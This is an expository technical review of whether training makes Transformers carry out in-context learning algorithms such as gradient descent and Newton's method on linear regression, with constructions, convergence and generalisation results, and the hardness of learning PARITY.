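# Whether training leads Transformers to in-context learning algorithms

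## In-context learning and what it means for training to find an algorithm

The Transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It passes a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers, through a stack of layers. The main operation in a layer is attention, which computes a weighted sum over the tokens of the sequence for each token and adds the result to that token. Standard Transformers also contain small feedforward networks and normalisation steps, which most of the theory leaves out. The function a Transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers inside these layers. During training, an optimiser starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower the model's error on a large number of examples.

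In-context learning means predicting the answer to a new query from examples in the prompt, with the model's weights left unchanged. Large language models can pick up new tasks this way after training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then ends in "chien", which the model can answer with "dog". Because the weights don't change, any learning has to happen within a single pass through the layers. One explanation is that the layers carry out a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples in the prompt. Researchers can write down weights that do this, but whether training finds such weights is a separate and harder question.

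### Linear regression as a test bed

Nobody can list all the tasks that a language model met in its training text, so it is hard to tell whether a prompt teaches the model something or only reminds it. Garg and colleagues got around this by training Transformers from scratch on synthetic prompts. For each prompt they drew a new weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries, drew inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a query $x_q$, and computed the labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$. All the random numbers came from a standard Gaussian distribution. The model received

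$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_q)$$

and had to predict $w^\top x_q$. Since $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, the answer cannot sit in the Transformer's weights. The information has to come from the $n$ pairs.

The main experiment used $d = 20$ and a 12-layer GPT-2-style Transformer with 9.5 million parameters, trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts. Garg and colleagues measured squared error divided by $d$, so always answering zero gives an error of 1. The model's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches exactly zero error at 20 examples, because 20 equations then determine 20 unknowns.

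Memorisation cannot explain these scores. The model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and even the best match among them for a new prompt would give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 different weight vectors did about as well as the original. The experiment does not show which algorithm the model uses, because different algorithms can make nearly the same predictions on the same prompts.

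### Attention, least squares and two kinds of gradient descent

Most theoretical work arranges the prompt as a matrix with one column per example and a zero in place of the missing label:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_n & x_q \\ y_1 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In a standard layer with one attention head, softmax attention replaces $Z$ by

$$Z + W_P W_V Z \;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K Z)^\top W_Q Z}{\rho}\right),$$

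where $W_K, W_Q, W_V$ and $W_P$ are the key, query, value and projection matrices and $\rho$ is a scaling constant. The product inside the bracket gives every pair of tokens a score. Softmax turns each column $v$ of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, by the rule $\exp(v_i)/\sum_s \exp(v_s)$.

Linear attention drops the softmax and merges the matrices in pairs, into $P = W_P W_V$ and $Q = W_K^\top W_Q$:

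$$Z + \frac{1}{n}\, P Z M \,(Z^\top Q Z).$$

The mask $M$ is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, so only the labelled examples contribute to the sum. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the last layer's output, up to a sign that varies between papers. Many proofs use this model because, without softmax, it is a polynomial in its weights and data.

Now for the algorithms such a model might run. Let $X$ be the matrix with columns $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $y$ the vector of labels. Least squares picks the $w$ that minimises

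$$R(w) = \frac{1}{2n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and when the inputs span all $d$ dimensions the answer is $(XX^\top)^{-1} X y$. Gradient descent avoids the matrix inverse. It starts at $w_0 = 0$ and repeats $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla R(w_k)$ with a step size $\eta$. It can be slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the step size by a matrix $A$, the preconditioner:

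$$w_{k+1} = w_k - A\, \nabla R(w_k).$$

If the preconditioner $A$ is the inverse of the prompt's own covariance matrix $\frac{1}{n} XX^\top$, one gradient descent step from zero gives exactly the least-squares answer. But a preconditioner stored in fixed weights has to be the same for every prompt. A reasonable compromise, as Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, is the inverse covariance of the input distribution, since the covariance of a long prompt will be close to that of the distribution.

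Two learning processes are easy to confuse here because both can be gradient descent. Training changes the Transformer's weights, written together as $\theta$, over many prompts. An algorithm inside the Transformer changes an estimate of $w$ as one prompt passes through the layers, without changing $\theta$. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) connects this second process with "mesa-optimization", a term from the AI safety literature for an optimiser that emerges inside a trained network.

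Theorists usually idealise the training process in two ways. They replace the error on a batch of prompts by the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of prompts,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y_\theta - w^\top x_q)^2\big],$$

where $\hat y_\theta$ is the model's prediction. They also let the size of the training steps shrink to zero. Gradient descent then becomes gradient flow, the differential equation $\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$.

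### Five claims

Gatmiry and colleagues ask whether training Transformers can "enable convergence to algorithmic solutions." An algorithmic solution is a setting of the weights that makes the model carry out a given procedure on every prompt in a given class. They prove that training can do this for linear Transformers that apply one block of weights repeatedly. Because a "yes" can mean several things, it helps to number the meanings from weakest to strongest.

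1. Some setting of the weights makes the Transformer carry out the algorithm.
2. The weights with the lowest population loss carry it out.
3. Gradient flow reaches those weights from a realistic start, meaning small random values throughout.
4. Ordinary training reaches them as well, with finite data, finitely many steps and a practical optimiser.
5. The trained model still acts as the algorithm on prompts unlike the training prompts.

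Claim 1 concerns expressivity, which is what a model can compute under some choice of weights. Claims 3 and 4 concern learnability, which is what the model learns to compute under a given training method. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its survey of earlier work, between studies of which algorithm a Transformer runs and studies of how gradient-based training produces the behaviour. Claim 2 falls between expressivity and learnability because it describes the target of training but not how training reaches it.

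### Why no claim guarantees the next

The same kind of model can implement several algorithms, so showing that it can implement one of them (claim 1) does not show that this one is the best. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives weights for masked linear attention that compute the least-squares answer to a simple regression task in closed form, while other constructions run gradient descent on such tasks. Because the loss depends only on predictions, it is lowest for whichever procedure the model can implement that predicts best on average over the training prompts, which may not be the one a researcher had in mind. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), a one-layer Transformer trains on the outputs of a gradient-descent teacher. The layer cannot match that teacher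 perfectly, and it provably converges to one step of normalised gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient.

Between claims 2 and 3 lies the shape of the loss, and a case with just two weights is enough to show the trouble. Take one layer of linear attention, inputs with a single dimension and unit variance, and very long prompts. Keep one weight $p$ in the matrix $P$ and one weight $a$ in $Q$, and set the rest to zero. The prediction is then close to $p\,a\,w\,x_q$, and the population loss becomes

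$$\mathcal{L}(p, a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - pa)^2.$$

Every pair with $pa = 1$ is a global minimiser, where the model predicts perfectly. But the gradient is also zero at $p = a = 0$, where the loss is ½. That point is a saddle, because the loss falls if $p$ and $a$ move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they take opposite signs. Gradient flow from $p = a = \varepsilon$ reaches a minimiser after spending a time of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ near the saddle. From $p = -a$, it converges to the saddle. A random start will almost never satisfy $p = -a$ exactly, but gradient flow still takes a long time to reach a minimiser if it starts close to that line.

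Real models have far more weights and many more places where training can slow down. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes training attention from small initial weights as repeated episodes in which the weights stay near a saddle for a long time, then abruptly leave in a new direction. In larger models, it is also harder to rule out that the flow ends at a poor solution.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, found the global minimiser for one layer of linear attention, which performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. As *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) points out, they did not prove that training converges to it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved this for starts where one entry of $P$ and one block of $Q$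 have equal size and everything else is zero. In the two-weight example, these starts correspond to the line $p = a$. Zhang and colleagues left other random starts to future work. For many layers, Ahn and colleagues could show only that certain critical points, where the gradient vanishes, implement several steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

Convergence proofs still commonly restrict the starting weights. The proof in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) requires them to start near the optimal weights, so it is closer to assuming claim 3 than to proving it.

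Gradient flow on the population loss also differs from how people train models in practice (claim 4). Ahn, Yun and colleagues (2023), in *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)*, trained three-layer linear Transformers on regression with $d = 5$ and $n = 20$. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, clearly beat plain stochastic gradient descent, as it does on full Transformers. The gradient noise was heavy-tailed, so a batch occasionally gave a gradient far from the average. Gradient flow has no noise and no step size, so a proof about it doesn't cover the effects of either. Noise can even help training by pushing the weights off a path that leads into a saddle.

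The number of steps matters too. When Garg and colleagues raised $d$ to 50, the loss barely moved in 500,000 steps. It came close to the optimum with a curriculum that began with inputs confined to five dimensions and added one dimension every 2,000 steps. A theorem about the limit of infinite time would not capture this difference. Limited data was less of an obstacle in their experiments at $d = 20$, where a million distinct prompts gave nearly the same error as an unlimited supply.

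Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, separate what a model can express from what ordinary training finds more cleanly. They used a gated convolutional network, a relative of linear attention that can express gradient descent exactly. Its mean squared error on least-squares problems was about $10^{-13}$ with weights set by hand, but stalled near $10^{-5}$ with ordinary training. On the easier task of outputting a single gradient, they found that the main obstacle was noise from small batches, and a training recipe designed to suppress it reduced the error to $10^{-13}$. They did not reach that precision on the full least-squares problem. An error of $10^{-5}$ would be fine for most statistical purposes, so how badly claim 4 fails here depends on how exactly the model has to follow the algorithm.

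On prompts unlike the training prompts, whether the model satisfies claim 5 depends on which algorithm is meant. Suppose a one-layer linear model has learned the ideal preconditioner for its training inputs, and a test prompt multiplies all the example inputs by a constant $c$. The covariance of the prompt grows by a factor of $c^2$ while the preconditioner stays the same, so the predictions are too large by a factor of $c^2$, as Zhang and colleagues show. Least squares would be unaffected. The model still takes one gradient step with a fixed preconditioner, so it satisfies claim 5 for that algorithm but not for least squares, although the two are nearly indistinguishable on long training prompts.

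Larger Transformers with softmax show a milder form of this weakness. Garg and colleagues rescaled either the hidden vector $w$ or the inputs and measured the error with 40 examples, where least squares has none:

| Scaling factor | Error, $w$ rescaled | Error, inputs rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (as in training) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
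| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

The same model performed well under some other changes, such as when the example inputs all came from one orthant (a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign) and the query came from another. Garg and colleagues concluded that it had learned linear regression with some generality. When Liu and colleagues later scaled up the regression targets tenfold for a 12-layer Transformer they had trained, its mean squared error grew by a factor of $10^8$, whereas gradient descent kept the same order of precision. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, 2025) reports sharp losses of accuracy on polynomial regression in models that were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. Naim attributes these losses to outputs that saturate at a finite value and to attention that concentrates on a few of the examples.

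Even the choice of optimiser can determine how a network behaves outside its training distribution. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser that gives all directions of a weight update equal size. They trained a small linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output on only some of the pairings. Both optimisers fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent also got the unseen pairings right, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorised each pairing separately.

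## How attention weights can encode gradient descent

Claim 1 says only that some setting of the weights makes a Transformer run gradient descent. For linear attention, von Oswald and colleagues proved it by writing the weights down. Their construction rests on a simple fact about squared error. If the weight vector changes from $w$ to $w + \Delta w$, the error on example $i$ becomes

$$(w + \Delta w)^\top x_i - y_i = w^\top x_i - (y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i).$$

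Moving the weight vector by $\Delta w$ therefore has the same effect on every error as leaving $w$ alone and subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each label. The prompt matrix has no column for $w$, but an attention layer can change the labels.

### One layer takes one step

Arrange the prompt as before, with one column per example and a last column for the query, whose label starts at zero. Let gradient descent start at $w_0 = 0$, and choose

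$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} I_d & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -\eta \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $Q$ keeps only the inputs, so the entry of $Z^\top Q Z$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the inner product $x_i^\top x_j$. The matrix $P$ keeps only the labels and multiplies them by $-\eta$. The layer leaves all inputs as they are and changes the label in column $j$ to

$$y_j - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_j.$$

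The gradient of $R$ at zero is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one gradient step from zero gives $w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i x_i$. The layer subtracts the updated linear model's prediction from each label, so $y_j$ becomes $y_j - w_1^\top x_j$. The query's label starts at zero and becomes $-w_1^\top x_q$, and flipping the sign gives the prediction.

In a standard attention head, this corresponds to setting both $W_K$ and $W_Q$ to $Q$, $W_P$ to $\eta$ times the identity, and $W_V$ to a matrix whose only nonzero entry is a $-1$ in the bottom-right corner. To start from another vector $w_0$, von Oswald and colleagues put $w_0^\top$ to the left of that $-1$ and set the query's initial label to $-w_0^\top x_q$.

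### More layers take more steps

After the first layer, the labels are residuals, the part of each $y_i$ that $w_1$ does not yet explain. A second layer with the same weights treats the residuals as labels. Suppose that after $k$ layers the label in column $i$ is $y_i - w_k^\top x_i$. The next layer subtracts

$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w_k^\top x_i)\, x_i^\top x_j = -\eta\, \nabla R(w_k)^\top x_j$$

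from the label in column $j$. This leaves $y_j - w_{k+1}^\top x_j$, where $w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla R(w_k)$ is the next gradient descent iterate. By induction, $L$ layers carry out $L$ steps, and the query's label ends at $-w_L^\top x_q$. The layers can all have the same weights, or each can have its own step size.

Take a prompt with two examples, $x = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x = (0,1)$ with label −1, and the query $(1,1)$. The only weight vector that fits both examples is $(2,-1)$, so the correct answer is 1. With step size 1 on the averaged loss $R$, the labels develop like this:

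| Layers | Label of (1,0) | Label of (0,1) | Label of the query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.875 | 0.875 |

The query has an inner product of 1 with both inputs, so the first layer changes its label by $-\frac{1}{2}(2 - 1) = -0.5$. Each layer halves the residuals. In general, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies them by $1 - \eta/2$ on this prompt, because the covariance of the two inputs is half the identity. A step size of 2 makes that factor zero, so the prediction is exactly 1 after one layer. With a step size above 4, the residuals grow from layer to layer.

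The mask $M$ matters from the second layer on. Without it, the query's own label, which is −0.5 after the first layer, would enter the sum as if it belonged to a third example, and the prediction after two layers would be 0.25 instead of 0.75.

### Where the preconditioner goes

Gradient descent with a single step size can converge slowly. If the second example is instead $x = (0,3)$ with label −3, which fits the same weight vector, the covariance has diagonal entries 0.5 and 4.5. The best fixed step size, 0.4, multiplies the two residuals by 0.8 and −0.8 in each layer, so it takes 21 layers to bring them below 1% of their original size.

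Adding a preconditioner to $Q$ fixes this. If we replace the identity block with a symmetric matrix $A$ and set the corner of $P$ to $-1$, the scores become $x_i^\top A x_j$, and by the same algebra each layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent with preconditioner $A$. If $A$ is the inverse of the covariance, with diagonal entries 2 and 2/9, one layer is exact again. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves a general version, in which gradient descent can start from any vector and each layer can have any $d \times d$ matrix as its preconditioner.

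Extra layers can increase the error when a fixed $A$ does not suit the prompt. In the original example with step size 2, doubling all inputs and labels leaves the correct answer for the query $(1,1)$ at 1, but one layer then predicts 4 and two layers predict −8.

Layers can partly overcome this by also changing the inputs. If the upper-left block of $P$ is $-\gamma n I_d$ instead of zero, the layer replaces every input $x_j$ by $(I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$. A small $\gamma$ shrinks inputs most in the directions where the prompt's inputs are longest. With the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$ and $\gamma = 1/13$, both inputs end up with length 12/13, and a plain gradient step of the right size then solves the problem exactly. $\gamma$ is still fixed, but $XX^\top$ comes from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++, and it matched their trained multi-layer models better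 than plain gradient descent did.

### Closer to a standard Transformer

The construction assumes that each example's input and label share one token, but in the prompts of Garg and colleagues they are separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues show that one additional attention layer can copy each label into its input's token, provided the tokens also encode their positions.

Two softmax heads can approximate one linear attention head. When the scores $s_i$ are small, softmax gives example $i$ a weight of about $(1 + s_i - \bar s)/n$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. Subtracting a second head with the opposite scores cancels the constant and leaves a term proportional to $s_i - \bar s$. If the inputs average to roughly zero, so do the scores, and the remaining term is roughly proportional to $s_i$, as in linear attention.

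The same design can handle nonlinear functions of the inputs if a feedforward network first turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$. The attention layer then takes a gradient step for a linear model on those features. *Continuum Transformers Perform In-Context Learning by Operator Gradient Descent* (2025) extends the design to prompts whose inputs and labels are functions. As before, the value matrix is zero except for a negative step size in the label block, and the proof is by induction over layers.

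### Stronger algorithms and their cost

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) kept the softmax and the feedforward networks. They showed that a single layer can copy numbers from an earlier token to a later one, multiply matrices inside a token, divide by a number inside it, or apply an affine map. They combined these operations to take a gradient step on one example in a constant number of layers, whereas one linear attention layer can take a step on all the examples at once.

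Their second program computes ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ to the squared error and has the solution $(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} X y$. To avoid inverting a matrix from scratch, it uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates a known inverse when one more example arrives:

$$(B + x x^\top)^{-1} = B^{-1} - \frac{B^{-1} x x^\top B^{-1}}{1 + x^\top B^{-1} x}.$$

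This takes only products and one division, but the tokens must be large enough to hold a $d \times d$ matrix. The theorem covers a single update, and handling more examples requires additional groups of layers.

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces softmax with a ReLU, the function $\max(0, t)$, divided by the number of tokens. Its tokens contain the current estimate of $w$, which allows losses other than squared error. For squared error, the gradient depends on $w$ only through the residuals, so a layer can update the labels without storing $w$. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, the gradient depends on $w^\top x_i$ and $y_i$ separately. Each attention head computes the ReLU of a linear combination of the two, and several heads together approximate the derivative of the loss. Squared error needs only a few heads, because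 its derivative is linear and $t = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$. For logistic regression, the bound on the number of heads grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For convex losses, $L$ gradient steps take $L + 1$ layers, and the total approximation error grows only linearly with $L$.

Bai and colleagues also cover the Lasso, which penalises the absolute values of the entries of $w$ and so sets many of them to exactly zero. After each gradient step, a feedforward network moves every entry towards zero and sets the small ones to zero, a procedure called proximal gradient descent. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) uses blocks of two attention and two feedforward layers that run an inexact form of this procedure, and bases a universal approximation result on these blocks.

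Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance. Newton's iteration for inverting a matrix depends on $\kappa$ only logarithmically. With $S = XX^\top$, it improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse by

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2.$$

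Each Newton step squares the error. If the iteration starts from a small multiple of the identity, $k$ Newton steps give the same estimate of $w$ as $2^k$ gradient steps. In the example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$, five Newton steps match 32 gradient steps and shrink the residuals to less than 0.1% of their original size.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fit each Newton step into one layer. Every token contains both $x_t$ and $M_k x_t$. Attention with scores $x_t^\top M_k x_j$ and values $M_k x_j$ sums over the examples and adds $-\frac{1}{2} M_k S M_k x_t$, and the feedforward network doubles the result. Three layers before the iteration set up the starting matrix, and five layers after it compute the prediction.

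In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) implement each Newton step with two layers of purely linear attention, compared with 13 layers in an earlier construction. They also build a Transformer that runs Newton's method for logistic regression, where each step must invert a new matrix of second derivatives. To reach error $\varepsilon$, the number of layers grows only like $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but the width grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$, which is a factor of $10^8$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

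The most ambitious constructions train one neural network inside another. Wu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, simulate $L$ gradient descent steps on an $N$-layer ReLU network with $(2N+4)L$ layers. The count follows the usual way of computing gradients in a deep network:

- $N$ attention layers run the inner network forwards on the examples.
- One attention layer computes the slopes of its activation functions, and one feedforward layer computes the derivative of the loss.
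- $N$ layers pass the derivatives backwards through the inner network.
- One attention layer takes the gradient step, and one feedforward layer keeps the weights within fixed bounds.

For a six-layer network, this takes 16 layers per training step, or 1,600 layers for 100 steps. The backward pass also uses layers that multiply entries of the same token together, which standard Transformers do not contain. Because the inner loss is not convex, the bound on the accumulated error grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wu and colleagues also give a softmax version with only $4L$ layers, but it relies on a universal approximation theorem and does not give explicit weights. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (2023) modifies the architecture so that one Transformer can run gradient descent on another inside it.

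| Procedure | Source | Attention | Layers | Other size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ gradient steps, linear regression | von Oswald and colleagues | linear | $L$ | 1 head |
| One gradient step on one example | Akyürek and colleagues | softmax | constant | width of order $d$ |
| One Sherman–Morrison update | Akyürek and colleagues | softmax | constant | width of order $d^2$ |
| Ridge regression to error $\varepsilon$ | Bai and colleagues | ReLU | about $2\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | at most 3 heads |
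| Lasso to error $\varepsilon$ | Bai and colleagues | ReLU | of order $1/\varepsilon$ | at most 2 heads |
| $k$ Newton steps, linear regression | Fu and colleagues | ReLU | $k + 8$ | width of order $d$ |
| One Newton step, matrix inversion | Giannou and colleagues | linear | 2 | 2 heads, width $4d$ |
| $L$ training steps of an $N$-layer network | Wu and colleagues | ReLU, plus multiplication layers | $(2N+4)L$ | heads of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ |

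These sizes are upper bounds, and they are hard to compare directly because each construction uses a different type of attention and arranges the tokens differently. These details can change what a Transformer can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) make the same point about the form of attention and numerical precision in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of Transformers as recognisers of formal languages.

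### What an existence proof leaves open

Many different weights compute the same function. In a single layer of linear attention, the prediction depends only on the last row of $P$ and the first $d$ columns of $Q$, so half of the entries in the two matrices can take any value. Multiplying $P$ by a nonzero number and dividing $Q$ by it also leaves the prediction unchanged. But equivalent weights can affect training differently. In the two-weight example with loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - pa)^2$, the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ make identical predictions, but the loss curves about 50 times more sharply at the second. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 converges if it starts close to the first setting, but moves away from the second even if it starts right next to it.

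In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) obtain the same gradient step by dividing the work differently between attention and the linear layer that follows it. Their value matrix is the identity, and the linear layer compares $w_0^\top x_i$ with $y_i$. They call their result an existence proof. They also point out that any sequence of weight changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ is formally gradient descent, because one can always choose a linear loss whose gradient produces $G_i$. Saying that a model runs gradient descent is therefore informative only if one also specifies the loss.

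A single Transformer can also contain several algorithms. Bai and colleagues construct one that runs ridge regression with different penalties, tests each result on held-out examples, and uses the best. Another Transformer they construct checks whether the labels look like classes or real numbers, then chooses between logistic and linear regression. The distinction between algorithms can also be unclear. Fu and colleagues argue that trained Transformers resemble Newton's method more than gradient descent, but they mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and reach similar speed.

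The proofs never use the training loss. The algebra of von Oswald and colleagues holds for every prompt and every step size $\eta$, including a negative one, with which each layer would make the fit worse. Whether a model learns a useful $\eta$ therefore has to depend on the loss and the training prompts. Akyürek and colleagues describe their bounds as what suffices to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* uses its equivalence to study the best preconditioners directly in place of a trained model's weights. This is convenient, but it assumes that training finds those preconditioners.

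Bai and colleagues prove that polynomially many training prompts are enough to learn their algorithms. This generalisation result limits how much worse a model can do on new prompts than on the training prompts. It does not establish whether gradient descent reaches a low error on the training prompts.

Ahn and colleagues recall an older example of the same gap. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992 that recurrent neural networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, yet such networks remained difficult to train. Impossibility results also apply to trained networks, because training cannot find weights that do not exist. For some functions, suitable weights exist, but researchers have proved that training does not find them.

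## Functions a Transformer can represent but training does not find

The best-known example is PARITY, which returns whether a string of $d$ bits has an even number of ones. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a Transformer can compute it with the help of layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Yet Transformers trained on PARITY keep failing at it. Unlike in-context regression, PARITY uses the same function for every prompt, so training has to encode that function in the weights.

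Two effects can keep training from finding a function that a Transformer can represent. Most settings of the weights produce functions of a very different kind, and the gradient may hardly depend on which function the model is supposed to learn. How hard it is to compute the best weights by any method is a separate question.

### Random weights rarely compute sensitive functions

The sensitivity of a function on a string is the number of bits whose flip changes the output. PARITY has sensitivity $d$ on every string of length $d$. FIRST, which returns the first bit, has sensitivity 1 on every string. MAJORITY returns whether ones outnumber zeros, so its sensitivity is about $d/2$ on nearly balanced strings and zero on all others.

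Hahn and Rofin (2024) showed that if a function's average sensitivity over all strings of length $d$ grows in proportion to $d$, any weights that compute the function lie in a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. PARITY meets this condition, but MAJORITY and FIRST do not, because their average sensitivities are only about $\sqrt{d}$ and 1.

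Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, use a finer measure, the sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have each sensitivity. They argue that in softmax attention, bounded weights give bounded attention scores, so each token receives a share of attention of order $1/d$. Flipping one bit therefore barely changes the final token's vector, which determines the model's answer. Only layer normalisation can magnify the change, because it divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries, which may be tiny.

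In practice, engineers add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this cap, no fixed weights can compute any non-constant function at all lengths with a fixed margin between the two answers. This limit on expressivity affects MAJORITY as much as PARITY.

Their main theorem covers $\epsilon = 0$. Suppose the weights of a Transformer with $L$ layers and vectors of width $m$ come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region. With probability 1, there is some length beyond which at least

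$$d^{\,\frac{m-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings of length $d$ have sensitivity zero. The proof bounds the volume of the "danger zones" where a standard deviation is small enough to cause a large magnification, then adds up the probabilities over all lengths. It follows that almost no weights compute PARITY or FIRST at long lengths, since neither function has a single string with sensitivity zero. MAJORITY has exponentially many, so the theorem does not exclude it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for MAJORITY fill a region of positive volume.

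This bias comes from the architecture, not just from the number of insensitive functions. At large $d$, a Boolean function chosen uniformly at random has at least one string of sensitivity zero with probability only about 63%.

Sensitivity was measured on strings of 100 bits in 500 random Transformers with two to six layers, for each of four common ways of drawing the weights. Most strings had sensitivity zero or close to it. Models then trained on 10,000 strings per function learned MAJORITY and FIRST perfectly, but the ones trained on PARITY did not reach the correct profile.

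FIRST is "provably unlearnable" for long inputs but easy to learn at length 100. The theorem doesn't specify how long the inputs must be, but a rough calculation puts the minimum at about 310 for a Transformer with width 512 and six layers. At shorter lengths $d$, the formula gives about $d^{37.6}$ strings, which is more than the $2^d$ that exist.

Training can find a function even when almost no weights compute it. In the earlier two-weight example, the solutions $pa = 1$ form a curve with zero area, and gradient flow still reaches it from almost every starting point. Kövér and colleagues infer learnability from volume by analogy with Bayesian inference, which can never assign positive probability to a set whose prior probability is zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference.

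### Gradients that hardly depend on the target

The second explanation concerns training itself. Write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, choose a hidden subset of $k$ of the $d$ bits, and let the label $y$ be their product. The learner sees only strings and labels. For a model $f_\theta$, the gradient of the population loss is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[f_\theta \nabla f_\theta] - \mathbb{E}[y\, \nabla f_\theta].$$

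Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. The labels from two different subsets are uncorrelated, because their product is itself the parity of some nonempty set of bits and averages to zero. The possible label functions therefore behave like perpendicular unit vectors, and the squared projections of $\nabla f_\theta$ onto all of them can add up to at most $\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_\theta\rVert^2$. If there are $H$ possible subsets, the average squared size of the second term is at most

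$$\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f_\theta\rVert^2.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published this bound in 2017. With $d = 64$ and $k = 32$, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ subsets, so the informative part of the gradient is typically less than a billionth of the size of $\nabla f_\theta$. Averaging over 100,000 random examples leaves sampling noise of around 0.3%, millions of times larger than the informative part.

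Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove this for training on a finite dataset, with $k$ proportional to $d$. The learner may use any model whose gradients are polynomially bounded, but each gradient it receives contains a tiny error, possibly chosen by an adversary. If the dataset is exponentially large, the squared error stays close to 1 after a polynomial number of gradients, even when the gradient errors are exponentially small. A model that always answers zero also has a squared error of 1. The guarantee is weaker for datasets of polynomial size, because different parities are no longer exactly uncorrelated on the sample.

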